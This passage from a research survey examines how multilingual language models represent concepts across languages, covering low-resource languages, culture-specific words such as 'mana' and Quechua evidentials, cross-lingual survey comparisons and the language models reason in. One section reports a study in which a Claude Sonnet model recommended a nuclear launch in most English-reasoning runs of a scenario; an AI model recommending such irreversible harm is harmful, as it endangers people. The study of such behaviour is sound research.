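This fits the view that reasoning is shared across languages, while cultural knowledge comes mostly from text in each language. The relationship is loose, since cost explained only a little over half of the variation in scores, and it was measured in only one language. The finding also shows that heavy English training is partly a choice. About 40% of the documents in Common Crawl, the large web archive behind many training sets, are in English, compared with about 90% of Llama 2's training text.

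### Quechua, Yoruba and Māori

Japanese developers can improve a model's answers about Japan by training it on billions more tokens of Japanese, but that much text does not exist in Quechua, Yoruba or Māori. The best available upper limit on how much of each of these languages a model has seen is still Llama 2's, under 0.005% of documents, because, as *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* notes, even the reports for newer model families give no detailed figures. The paper's own estimates, from 100,000 generated texts per model, cannot fill the gap, since a model that wrote in Yoruba 0.005% of the time would produce only about five Yoruba texts.

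These languages probably also need many tokens per word, for different reasons. A Quechua word can carry a whole phrase, as in "wasiykunapi" (in my houses), which consists of "wasi" (house), "-y" (my), "-kuna" (plural) and "-pi" (in). As with Arabic, a token list built from other languages is unlikely to split the word at those points. Yoruba marks tone with accents, which are the only difference between "ọkọ" (husband), "ọkọ́" (hoe) and "ọkọ̀" (vehicle). If a token list splits off the accents, or writers leave them out, as they often do online, the model has to use context to tell these words apart. Māori marks long vowels with a line, which distinguishes "kēkē" (armpit) from "keke" (cake). A token list with few entries for such letters may break even short words into pieces.

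Test scores are of limited help. MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems used to compare performance across languages, includes none of the three languages. Its only African language is Swahili, which has far more text online. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Llama 3.1 8B solved 78.8% of the problems in English and 54.8% in Swahili, and Gemma 3 27B solved 96.0% and 84.4%. Both models did better in Swahili than in Japanese, so the amount of text is a poor guide to math scores even among languages that models handle fairly well. Belebele is available in Yoruba and Māori, but Ravisankar and colleagues limited their experiments to languages that the models officially support, which excludes both.

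The content of the training text may matter as much as the amount. For many languages with little digital text, the Bible is among the longest documents available, and other common sources are encyclopedia pages and official information translated from English or, in the case of Quechua, often from Spanish. Not all text in these languages is translated. Libraries have digitized many pages of Māori-language newspapers from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and Yoruba has news sites and a large literature, but a web crawl does not collect everything.

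A model that learned Quechua mostly from translations could have a region of its middle layers that contains only Quechua and still organize that region around the concepts of the source languages. A model learns what a word means from the words around it. In a translation, the original determines which things appear together and which of them a sentence distinguishes, and the translator picks the nearest Quechua word for each. The spelling, suffixes and word order are still Quechua, which is enough to set the hidden states apart from those of every other language, so a cluster probe would correctly assign them to Quechua at every layer. In Dumas and colleagues' notation, the language part $z_\ell$ would be Quechua, while the concept part $z_C$ would follow the original, which need not be English. If a model learned its concepts from Quechua translations of Spanish pages, Spanish would shape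 those concepts.

The same problem affects the tools. Ravisankar and colleagues build on MEXA, a score that counts how often a sentence's hidden state is closest to that of its own translation. Its developers computed it from the Bible and from FLORES-200, a set of sentences translated from English into about 200 languages. A low score for a language would show that the model fails to connect it with English, but a high score would show little about the shape of the space, because a sentence translated from English should be close to the original whether the concepts are neutral or English.

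No published study appears to have patched or steered hidden states in Quechua, Yoruba or Māori to find which concepts a model uses for them. Martins and Dunn's classifier shows that even a small model distinguishes about 200 languages, but a model would also distinguish Quechua if it had learned the language from translations. One could test the effect of translation directly by training two small models on the same amount of text in one language, one on original writing and the other on translations from English, and comparing how they organize the same words. Yoruba or Māori would be easier to start with than Quechua, since both have enough original writing for a small model if someone collects it.

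## What happens to concepts that English lacks

Experiments with words such as "flower" and "lemon" cannot show what happens to concepts that English lacks. Such concepts are hard to test partly because they can differ from English ones in at least four ways. A word can cover a different range of things from any English word. A grammar can mark a distinction that English expresses only with optional phrases. A word can apply to much the same situations as an English word but support different conclusions. And a word can name something that many English speakers do not believe exists. A hidden state could preserve one of these differences and lose another, so each needs separate evidence.

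### Four ways for a concept to differ

The Māori word "whenua" means both "land" and "placenta". *The placenta*, in Te Ara, the online encyclopedia of New Zealand, describes the lands that rise above the sea as placentas from the womb of Papatūānuku, the earth. Families traditionally bury a newborn's placenta in a significant place, and Royal writes in *Papatūānuku* that this reinforces the relationship between the child and the land of its birth. The two meanings of a word can be separate concepts, as with English "bank", which names a financial institution and the side of a river. But Māori speakers connect the two meanings of "whenua", and a translator who has to choose "land" or "placenta" loses that connection.

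The grammar of Cuzco Quechua lets speakers mark how they know what they are saying. Faller (2002), in *Semantics and Pragmatics of Evidentials in Cuzco Quechua*, describes three suffixes for this, which linguists call evidentials:

| Sentence | Content | Speaker's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Parashanmi" | It is raining | The speaker sees the rain |
| "Parashansi" | It is raining | Someone told the speaker |
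| "Parashanchá" | It may be raining | The speaker infers or guesses it |

The grammar does not require a suffix. But when a speaker leaves it out, listeners usually assume direct grounds, so it is hard to make a statement without conveying something about the evidence. The suffix "-si" does not commit the speaker to the claim. In one of Faller's examples, a speaker uses it to say that some people left her a lot of money, then adds that they did not leave her a single cent. An English translation that omitted the suffix's meaning would be a contradiction. "Probably" is no substitute, because it expresses how certain the speaker is, and Faller (2011) notes that certainty and source are distinct categories.

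Faller (2006), in *Evidentiality and Epistemic Modality at the Semantics/Pragmatics Interface*, represents a speech act as *F*(*p*), where *p* is the content and *F* is what the speaker does with it, such as asserting it. She analyzes the evidentials as modifying *F*, while others argue that they belong to the meaning of the sentence. If Faller is right, "Parashanmi" and "Parashansi" have the same content *p*, and an experiment that examined only a model's hidden state for "rain" would miss the difference between them.

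Yoruba has two verbs, "mọ̀" and "gbàgbọ́", that dictionaries translate as "know" and "believe". In *Knowledge, Belief, and Witchcraft*, Hallen and Sodipo (1986) concluded that "mọ̀" applies to what a person has witnessed and understood, and "gbàgbọ́" to what a person accepts from others. In English, someone who learned at school that the Pacific is the largest ocean knows that it is. By Hallen and Sodipo's account, the right Yoruba verb would be "gbàgbọ́". If someone "mọ̀" that a bridge has collapsed, a listener can conclude that the person saw it, which does not follow from English "knows".

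Other philosophers have objected that this analysis leaves unclear what counts as witnessing something and that it misrepresents how Yoruba forms complex concepts. The contrast is therefore one interpretation of Yoruba usage, and some speakers may not follow it.

The Māori word "mana" differs in another way. English translations include "authority", "prestige" and "power", and Royal describes "mana whenua" as spiritual authority in a given area. In many Māori accounts, mana comes from gods and ancestors, and places and objects can have it as well as people. Saying that a river has mana describes the river itself, unlike saying that a school has prestige, which describes what people think of the school. Royal explains that, in the traditional view, mana whenua involves no sense of owning the land, because a person is a child of the earth. An English speaker can understand the concept without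 believing that mana exists.

The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that any conceptual scheme could be impossible to translate into ours. None of these four cases depends on such a scheme, since a few English sentences can explain each of them.

### How far meanings vary between languages

Many words differ in meaning from their translations. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages by checking whether a word's neighbors, the words that occur in similar contexts, matched the neighbors of its translations. Words for numbers, quantities and kinship matched best, while words for natural kinds, common actions and artifacts matched much less well. Meanings were more similar between languages whose speakers lived close together, had similar cultures or shared a history.

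Kinship terms matched well even though languages divide up families differently. Hindi, for example, has one word for a father's elder brother ("tau") and another for his younger brother ("chacha"), while English uses "uncle" for both. These words all occur among other words for relatives, so they can have similar neighbors despite covering different relatives. A high match therefore does not show that two words mean the same thing. The same caution applies to comparisons of hidden states.

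*Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) searched 2,474 languages for words that, like "whenua", express two concepts. Persian, for instance, has one word for both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one for both grief and anxiety. These patterns in emotion words differed a good deal between language families, though less between neighboring ones. But every family distinguished emotions mainly by how pleasant they are and how much they arouse the body.

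Linguistic relativity, the idea that such differences affect how people think, is a separate question. Few researchers now defend the strong version, in which people cannot think what their language cannot express. The evidence for weaker versions is mixed. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer, Witthoft et al., 2007) found that Russian speakers told two blues apart faster when the blues had different names. English speakers had no such advantage, and the Russian speakers lost theirs while doing a verbal task. Language seems to have affected their judgments as they made them, without permanently changing how they saw color.

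*Evidentiality in language and cognition* (Papafragou, Li and colleagues, 2007), the best-known test of whether evidentials affect thought, compared children aged three and four who were learning Korean, which has evidential markers, with children learning English. The children learning Korean were no better at keeping track of how someone had found something out.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that working through English could bias a model's emotional stance or its reasoning about time. They cite research on Aymara, an Andean language whose speakers describe the past as in front of them. However, the findings about people do not transfer easily to models. The English-speaking children had seen some things and heard about others, and could learn the difference without a suffix that marks it. A model trained only on text has no such experience and has to learn the distinction from how people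 write about it, so language could matter more for a model than for a person.

### What averaging can hide

Dumas and colleagues provide the best evidence that models share concepts between languages. They averaged a concept's hidden states over five languages and found that the model could still translate and define it. They acknowledge that they tested only very simple concepts. Their words came from the vocabulary of Basic English, a simplified form of English, so they could not have included a concept that has no English word. They name one concept they did not test, the German "Waldeinsamkeit", which is the feeling of solitude and closeness to nature that comes from being alone in the woods.

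To allow for culture-specific concepts, one can add a third part to their sum of a concept and a language, for what a language contributes to this concept in particular:

$$h_{C,\ell} = z_C + z_\ell + z_{C,\ell}$$

For "mana", $z_C$ might be what the word has in common with "authority", $z_\ell$ what marks any Māori word as Māori, and $z_{C,\ell}$ what distinguishes mana from authority. Averaging over five languages gives

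$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} h_{C,\ell_i} = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i} + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{C,\ell_i}$$

The shared part keeps its full length, and each language's own contribution shrinks to a fifth. Suppose, with invented lengths, that "lemon" has a large shared part and a small specific part, while "mana" has a larger specific part:

| Concept | Shared part | Specific part, one language | Specific part after averaging | Specific relative to shared, before and after |
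|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lemon" | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 10%, then 2% |
| "mana" | 6 | 8 | 1.6 | 133%, then 27% |

Averaging removes almost nothing that matters from "lemon", and the model still answers correctly, but averaging removes most of what separates "mana" from "authority". The model might then translate the average into Chinese as the word for "authority", and a test that accepts the nearest dictionary translation could mark that correct. Success with "lemon" is therefore weak evidence that the model can handle "mana", and even success with "mana" would be ambiguous on such a test.

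The result would also depend on which languages are averaged. Hawaiian, Samoan and Tahitian also have the word "mana". An average over five Polynesian languages would preserve what their concepts of mana have in common, but an average over Māori, German, Dutch, Chinese and Spanish would not.

Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, estimated how much of the variation among a model's hidden states comes from the concept, the language and the combination of the two. The model was a small version of NLLB-200, which Meta built to translate between 200 languages. For 101 basic words, such as "water" and "night", in 135 languages, the concept accounted for 44.7% of the variation, the language for 25.7% and the combination for 29.6%. When Mathewson placed each word in the same English sentence, the language's share fell to 3.8%, but the combination's share rose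 slightly to 31.8%.

So even for basic vocabulary, nearly a third of the variation does not fit a simple sum of concept and language. Only some of it can reflect differences in meaning, because it also includes the effects of ambiguous English entries, such as "bark" and "fly", and of words that are rare in the training text, such as "louse". Still, some of the pattern seems to reflect meaning. Words for people had an average similarity across languages of 0.77 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.45 for pronouns and words such as "this". Mathewson points out that languages differ in the distinctions their pronouns make. Māori and Quechua, for example, distinguish a "we" that includes the listener (Māori "tātou") from one that does not ("mātou"), while English uses "we" for both.

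### Words without a one-word match

If a model had the Māori concept of whenua, which means both land and placenta, its hidden states for "land" and "placenta" should be more closely connected in Māori than in English. One could test this by copying the hidden state of "whenua" from a neutral sentence into an English prompt that asks for a definition. A model that had replaced "whenua" with its nearest English counterpart would define only land. A model that had learned two unrelated words with the same spelling might give either definition. The best evidence for one connected concept would be that the model is more likely to write about a person's ties to a place after a Māori passage about burying a placenta than after its English translation.

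Nobody appears to have run this test, but Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) came close for emotion words in Korean and English in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*. They used a dictionary that marks which emotion words have no one-word translation in the other language. They found 19 such adjectives in Korean and 27 in English, and compared them with more than 200 in each language that do have a one-word translation. They put every word into the sentence "I am X", or its Korean equivalent, and ran the sentences through models trained only on these two languages. They measured how similar each word's vector was to that of its nearest neighbor in the other language.

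The researchers repeated the measurement in 4,000 variants, which differed in the model, layers, vector processing and test words. Words without a translation tended to be further from their nearest neighbor than translatable ones in 94% of the variants for Korean words and 97% for English words. A classifier trained on these similarities ranked a randomly chosen untranslatable word above a translatable one 81% of the time for Korean and 76% for English. It found 18 of the 19 untranslatable Korean words and 26 of the 27 English ones, but also flagged some translatable words.

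The large distance counts against the idea that a model replaces a missing concept with the closest one in its other language, since the distance would then be small. It does not show that the model has the right concept, because a word can also be far from its neighbors if it is rare or the model has learned it poorly. The vectors came from the first layer, the last layer or an average of the last four, so the results do not show whether the distance persists in the middle layers, where languages share the most. The models were also trained on far more Korean text than any model has for Quechua, Yoruba or Māori.

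Other studies of emotion report more similarity between languages. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that emotions occupy similar regions of a model's hidden states in English, Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) built separate emotion spaces for English and Chinese from features inside two models, and found that pleasantness and arousal, the two dimensions Jackson and colleagues report, underlie these spaces. These broader findings are compatible with Jung and colleagues' result, because two languages can arrange emotions along the same dimensions and still draw the boundaries between words differently. Neither study tests a concept such as Waldeinsamkeit, because both use standard labels such as "joy" that have counterparts in each language.

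Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, tested kinship terms by asking five open-weight models to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. The prompts specified the relative in English, for example "father's elder brother". The best model, GLM-5.1, used an accepted term in 72.29% of its messages, and the worst, Llama-3.3-70B, in 24.24%. They also gave two of the models multiple-choice questions about the same relationships. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B chose the right term in 90.67% of the questions but used it in only 36.00% of its messages.

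The models therefore often fail to use distinctions that they can recognize. But the recognition test probably overstates what they know, since its wrong options were not chosen to be close relatives and the right term was already given. In about half of the failed messages, the model wrote another kinship term from the list. GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, used the Hindi word for a father's mother, "dadi", for a mother's mother. In Hindi, the five models together scored 43.3 percentage points higher on relatives on the father's side than on the corresponding relatives on the mother's side, but in Korean the difference was only 4.0 points.

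English could not have caused that error by itself, because "grandmother" applies equally to both sides of the family. More likely, models default to the word that is most common in their training data. This matters for languages with little text, where the less common word in such a pair may be almost absent. Pardasani and Singh did not examine hidden states, so they cannot say whether the models lose the distinction in the middle layers or only when they choose a word.

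### Distinctions in the grammar

For Quechua evidentials, one could compare hidden states for sentences that differ only in "-mi" and "-si". A difference would not be enough, because different tokens produce different hidden states in any model. The model would also have to use the difference for something other than spelling. One could test this by building a steering vector from the two sets of sentences and adding it while the model answers a question about whether the speaker saw the event. If the vector also made the model more likely to write "reportedly" in English, the distinction would be part of the space that the languages share.

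Schut and colleagues found that grammatical words seldom pass through English, so a model might handle the suffixes separately from its nouns and verbs. But choosing "-si" correctly requires keeping track of how the speaker learned something, which may depend on a sentence several paragraphs earlier. A model could produce correct suffixes in its last layers by imitating common phrases and still lose track of how the speaker learned it.

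In *Language Unalignability*, Hsieh and Lian (2026) argue that no translation can fully preserve some concepts, including evidentials and honorifics (forms that mark respect). They represent a concept as a cloud of points, one for each sentence in which a word occurs. A good mapping to another language should align the centers of the two clouds and also preserve which uses of the word lie close to each other. Their example is Mandarin "xīnkǔ le", which acknowledges someone's hard work and whose social meaning depends on who says it to whom. If a system always translates it as "good job", the centers may match while the differences between uses disappear.

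This explains another weakness of averaging, which keeps the center of the cloud but discards its arrangement. Whether evidentials are impossible to map depends, by definition, on the model and on how much distortion one accepts. Hsieh and Lian propose ways to measure this but have not yet reported measurements for any concept of this kind.

Their one experiment on activity inside models concerns Yami, an Austronesian language from Taiwan whose ethnic community numbers about 5,000. In all nine models they tested, the three languages with activity most similar to Yami's were also Austronesian. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the similarity was 0.856 for Māori and 0.755 for English. However, the pattern may reflect how little text these languages have more than their grammar or concepts. Across 16 languages, those with more web text tended to be farther from Yami (*r* = 0.879), and the unrelated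 languages Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa were about as close to Yami as its Austronesian relatives were. A researcher who found that Quechua is far from English inside a model would therefore first have to rule out that the distance reflects how little Quechua text there is.

Hsieh and Lian also tried to improve translation by limiting which neurons they trained to those that seemed specific to a language. This worked no better than training random neurons. They take this as a sign that a model can represent a regularity that researchers cannot use to change its behavior. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because Hsieh and Lian left other components trainable, and the models could also adapt through those.

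### Associations and inferences

A model that has learned the Yoruba distinction should represent "mọ̀" differently depending on whether someone saw an event or heard about it, and should not do the same for "know". One could test whether the model uses the distinction by replacing the hidden state of "knows" in "Ade knows that the bridge collapsed" with that of "mọ̀", then asking whether Ade saw it happen. This should make the model more likely to answer yes, and using "gbàgbọ́" instead should make it less likely. If neither changed the answer, the model would probably be treating the verbs as translations of "know" and "believe". This is plausible for models that learned Yoruba largely from translated text, including the Bible, which uses "gbàgbọ́" for religious faith.

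The closest experiment concerns associations rather than inferences. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages, including Chinese, Persian and Indonesian. All had the same design, token list and training recipe. They tested whether the second language changes a model's associations with English words. For example, a bilingual model might place "wedding dress" closer to red, and an English-only model closer to white.

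Two models trained separately arrange their vectors differently, so the researchers first rotated one model's vectors to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then measured where each of 1,000 other English concepts fell between 50 pairs of opposites, such as "individual" and "collective". Two English-only models that start from different random values also disagree somewhat, so the researchers subtracted that disagreement. A difference between the bilingual and English-only models remained in all 32 comparisons. On average, it was largest in the middle layers, and different second languages could move the same concept in opposite directions.

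This is good evidence that the middle layers do not simply adopt the associations of English text, but it is hard to attribute the whole difference to the second language. When the English-only and bilingual models were trained on the same amount of English, the median difference was 0.16 or 0.18, depending on whether the English documents were also the same. When the researchers instead matched the total amount of training, the English-only models were trained on twice as much English, and the median rose to 0.53 and 0.32. Some of the larger effect probably comes from that extra English.

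The experiment also shows only that concepts moved, not that they moved toward the associations of people who speak the second language. The second language made up half of the training steps, but in a model trained on very little Yoruba or Māori, English associations would be much more likely to shape the Yoruba and Māori words than the reverse.

A model can process several languages in shared layers and still make different associations in each. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* reports that Llama-3.2-1B completed "The best dish is" with answers that suited each language, although the languages shared middle layers just as they did for simpler prompts. This result does not show whether the model chose the dish in those layers or later.

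Defining a concept that English lacks, such as "gbàgbọ́", in the prompt would probably help, but a model may still reason less reliably with it than with "believe", whose connections to other concepts it has learned from English text. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (Pashby, 2026) tested models on 500 pairs of logically identical kinship problems, one with familiar words and the other with invented terms that the prompt defined. The models did better with the familiar words, by 35.6 percentage points in Qwen3.8-27B and by 5.4 points in the larger Qwen3.8-Max. Giving a model more room to reason, or changing the wording of the prompt, could shrink the gap considerably.

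### What a model takes to exist

No published experiment appears to have tested a concept like mana inside a model. Finding that the hidden state for "mana" lies near those for "authority", "ancestor" and "land" would not be enough to show that the model has the Māori concept, because it could learn those associations from English descriptions of Māori beliefs. English text also uses "mana" for the magical energy that players spend in many fantasy games, probably more often than for the Māori concept. One of the first checks would be whether a Māori sentence about the mana of a river produces a hidden state close to those for spells and potions.

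A more demanding test would check whether a model distinguishes "this river has mana" from "people believe that this river has mana". Researchers have found directions in hidden states that track whether a model treats a statement as true. One could use such a direction to compare Māori sentences that take mana for granted with their English translations and with Māori sentences that only report the belief. If the model treated the river's mana as a fact in Māori but as a belief in English, its account of what exists would depend on the language of the text. If it represented both as reports of a belief, its Māori sentences would reflect an outside observer's viewpoint, even if every word were correct.

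The result would still need careful interpretation, because models also track what a particular writer would say. A model can continue a story about dragons without treating dragons as real, so it might take mana for granted in Māori only because Māori writers usually do. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the hidden state's position along the truth direction and check whether the model then draws different conclusions about the river itself, such as what would harm its mana, and not only about what people say. The test also needs a model that writes Māori well enough to draw such conclusions, and Māori speakers to judge whether they are correct.

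## Whether the language of the conversation changes the answer

Finding out whether a model treats a river's mana as real requires access to its hidden states. Asking a model the same question in two languages and comparing the answers is much easier, and it also works for closed commercial models. But a difference between the answers is hard to interpret without knowing what speakers of the two languages would say, because a model's French answer may be closer to French speakers' views than its English answer is, or further from them.

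Many researchers use the World Values Survey for this comparison. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the survey's latest wave covers 66 countries, with more than 1,000 respondents in each and questionnaires in more than 50 languages. The survey requires a translation only for languages that at least 15% of a country's population speak as a first language. Māori is far below that level in New Zealand, so there may be no answers in Māori to compare with a model's. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) describes a debate among researchers about whether one questionnaire can measure values accurately in different cultures. If a translated question means something slightly different, a gap between two countries' averages reflects that difference in meaning as well as differences in opinion.

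### Comparing models with speakers

In some models, answers move toward the views of people who speak the language. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that matching the language to the country had the strongest effect in EuroLLM, up to 0.37 on the paper's measure, probably because its training text is largely European. The results for Qwen were more uniform. The study also examined correlations between answers to different questions. For example, people who consider religion important may also tend to disapprove of divorce, and a model could match a country's average on both questions while missing that link. The models' correlation patterns were simpler than human ones and differed from them by 1.1 to 2.1, while human patterns differed from each other by only 0.64 to 0.95.

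*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) compared English and Chinese prompts about emotions. Research on people suggests that East Asian languages should favor calm, pleasant feelings as an ideal, but the models rated such feelings higher in English (4.93) than in Chinese (4.72). The difference is only 0.21 points, but because the models' ratings varied so little, it equals 0.92 standard deviations, which is usually considered a large effect. English prompts often raised the ratings for excited feelings too, so the paper concludes that English makes the models more emotionally expressive in general and does not activate a Western outlook.

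*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral judgments varied with the language, but less regularly, and matched native speakers' values only in scattered cases. Part of the study used dilemmas that native speakers had judged in their own languages, so translation cannot explain the results.

Changing the language of the prompt sometimes makes little difference. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) had models predict how appropriate people in different societies find everyday behaviors. The main prompts were in English, but the researchers repeated the task in local languages for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The models then predicted somewhat more variation between societies, but every model still predicted less than the survey measured.

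Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, collected 1.1 million replies from eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. They asked about the behavior of characters in up to 105 short stories, some of it acceptable, some contested and some clearly wrong. Each story's score, from 0 to 1, is the share of clear replies that make a particular judgment, such as that the act was wrong. The same model's scores in two languages differed by an average of 0.10 per story, compared with 0.15 for two different models in the same language, so the choice of model mattered somewhat more than the choice of language. Nobody has put the same stories to speakers of all six languages, so the study cannot show whether using a language brings a model's judgments closer to those of its speakers.

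### Why a different answer need not mean a different concept

Huang and colleagues show that a model's answer can change between "yes" and "no" while its judgment stays the same. An English speaker who disagrees can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no". In Japanese, はい ("yes") in reply to a neutral negative question confirms the negative, so it means "I do not agree". The researchers had models begin each reply with yes or no and complete the sentence, then compared a reading based on the first word with one based on the whole sentence. The first-word reading counted "yes" as support for the view named in the question. The two readings disagreed on 3.3% of replies to ordinary questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones.

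The sentences themselves gave nearly the same judgments as replies that the model could begin however it liked, with a median correlation of 0.94. The meaning of "yes" also varied between models. When asked in Japanese "Do you not oppose?", Claude Opus 5 tended to say "yes" when it opposed the act, while Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to say "yes" when it did not. Even with ordinary questions, all eight models leaned toward "no" in all six languages, and the size of this bias depended on the combination of model and language. In a study that counts yes and no answers, these habits could look like cultural differences.

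A model's opinion can genuinely change with the language while its concepts stay the same. Suppose a model advises an adult child to live with aging parents when asked in Korean but advises against it in English. It could use the same concept of family duty both times and treat the language as a clue to who is asking and what advice that person expects. In Dumas and colleagues' notation, the later layers would combine the same concept part $z_C$ with a different language part $z_\ell$.

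Identical answers can also come from different concepts. A model might give the same answer with English "know" and Yoruba "mọ̀" but draw different conclusions from it. A concept affects what follows from an answer as well as the answer itself, so evidence about concepts has to come from several connected questions. The correlation patterns in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* do relate answers across questions, but they show how opinions go together, not what the words mean.

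### Models that reason in English

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, often in English even when the user writes in another language. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) summarizes a study of 18 languages in which general-purpose models kept to the language of the prompt more than 95% of the time. Reasoning models were much less consistent, especially in their reasoning. In *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, the base model reasoned in the user's language less than 1% of the time.

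The effect of the conversation's language depends partly on how developers train the model. *x1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models reason in Russian about Russian math problems and in Chinese about Chinese ones without any special training. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) describes training that rewarded models for reasoning in a particular language. When the reward was for English, 90.7% of the responses contained English reasoning, and when it was for the language of the prompt, 94.9% used the training language.

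Making a model reason in the user's language instead of English usually lowers its accuracy. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) tested six open-weight reasoning models on the MGSM math problems and on graduate-level science questions. They set the reasoning language with an instruction and by starting the reasoning with a phrase in that language, such as "Ok, let me think step by step". Reasoning in English generally gave more correct answers, and its advantage was larger for the science questions and for languages with less text available. On the science questions, the gap was smaller for Danish than for the five Indian languages, which have less text. *DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages, also found a wider gap for languages with less text, but the strongest models relied less on English than open-weight models did.

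Reasoning in English can also fail because the model mistranslates the question. In one Hindi problem, Mike writes to three pen pals and sends each of them two letters a week. When reasoning in English, the model took this as two letters in total and reached the wrong answer, but it reasoned correctly in Hindi. Saji and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to identify such errors. When models reasoned in English about the math problems, mistranslation accounted for 77% of wrong answers in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. These figures are rough, since GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators on only 77% of the 150 cases the annotators checked.

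The loss of accuracy can be avoided. In *MET*, instructing the model to reason in the user's language lowered its score by an average of 2.17 points. After training, the model reasoned in the user's language about 90% of the time without the instruction, and scored 1.23 points higher than the original model when it was free to use English. *Building Multilingual Bridges* cites evidence that reasoning in the user's language improves answers to culturally grounded questions, although it reduces accuracy on tasks that need a lot of reasoning.

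The language a model reasons in can also change its recommendation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave a Claude Sonnet model a scenario in which it could recommend a nuclear launch, and varied the language of the prompt and of the reasoning separately. The table gives the share of runs in which the model recommended a launch.

| Language of the prompt | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
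|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The reasoning language had the larger effect. Translating the scenario cannot explain the drop from 93% to 37%, because both conditions used the same English text. But the English launch rate was only 40% when the prompt did not specify a reasoning language, so the result also depends on the prompt's wording. The drop does not show that the model has a different concept of nuclear war in Japanese. Japanese text may link nuclear weapons more often to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which could make the model less likely to recommend a launch.

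### Hidden reasoning in 11 languages

A model may settle on an answer before its written reasoning gets there, so the language it writes in does not necessarily show how it reasons internally. Liu and colleagues, in their study of large reasoning models, tested this with three versions of Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek had trained to reason, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They made the models reason in the language of each MGSM problem, cut the reasoning off after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and asked for the answer immediately. Their latent reasoning score is

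$$\text{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\big(1 - g(r)\big)\,dr$$

Here *a*(*r*) is the share of problems the model answers correctly when given a fraction *r* of its reasoning, and *g*(*r*) is the share of those correctly answered problems whose answer already appears in the given part. The score is high when the model can answer correctly from an early part of its reasoning that does not yet contain the answer.

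The 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 in English, 0.51 in German, 0.45 in Chinese and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu. The smallest model scored 0.38 in English and 0.08 in Swahili. On much harder competition problems, none of the three models scored above 0.06 in any language. Part of the early success comes from memorization. When the researchers changed one number in problems that a model had solved without written reasoning, the model still gave the original answer to about 30% of them in most languages.

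Predictions develop similarly across the layers in every language. This is weak evidence that they pass through English representations, because the answers were numbers. The logit lens could show when a number became likely, but not which language's representations had led to it.

Liu and colleagues therefore compared the hidden states during reasoning in each language with those for the same problem in English:

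- German states were consistently similar to English ones, and nearly as similar on problems the model got wrong as on those it got right. The similarity therefore does not come only from reaching the same correct answer.
- Thai states were closer to English on problems that the model solved.
- Swahili states were less similar to English whether or not the answer was correct, and relatively close to those of other languages.

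The researchers think the English-centered path is clearest in languages with a lot of text. But they did not change any hidden states, and a shared space in which Swahili lies further from the well-represented languages would give similar results. Patching from languages other than English would help distinguish these two explanations, but Ravisankar and colleagues did not try that either.

Among the 11 languages, Swahili is probably the best guide to Yoruba, Quechua and Māori. The model also solved fewer Swahili problems early, so Swahili's greater distance from English isn't evidence that the model reasons well in Swahili.

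### Thinking in one language and answering in another

If a model processes different languages differently, changing the language it reasons in might change its answers. Xu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* by giving English questions that have no single right answer to three Qwen3 models and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model.

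They controlled the language of the model's reasoning by writing its first words. To make a model think in Hebrew, they began its reasoning with the Hebrew for "Okay, the user is asking". After the reasoning, they inserted an English sentence saying that the answer would be only in English, so that they could compare the answers directly. According to a language identifier, on average, at least 98% of the reasoning was in the intended language and at least 95% of the answers were in English.

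For each question, a model wrote 15 answers, and a second model sorted them into groups of equivalent answers. The distinct score is the number of groups divided by the number of answers, so 15 answers in six groups score 40%. The researchers also measured how similar the answers were in meaning, using the average cosine similarity between their vectors. In one setting, the model reasoned in the same language for all 15 answers, while in the mixed setting it used a different language for each. The table gives distinct scores on NoveltyBench, one of two sets of 100 questions.

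| Model | English | Chinese | French | Norwegian | Occitan | Hebrew | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6% | 29.0% | 33.9% | 39.7% | 38.9% | 41.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.2% | 28.8% | 29.5% | 34.6% | 33.3% | 36.9% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.0% | 37.8% | 40.8% | 40.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 46.5% |
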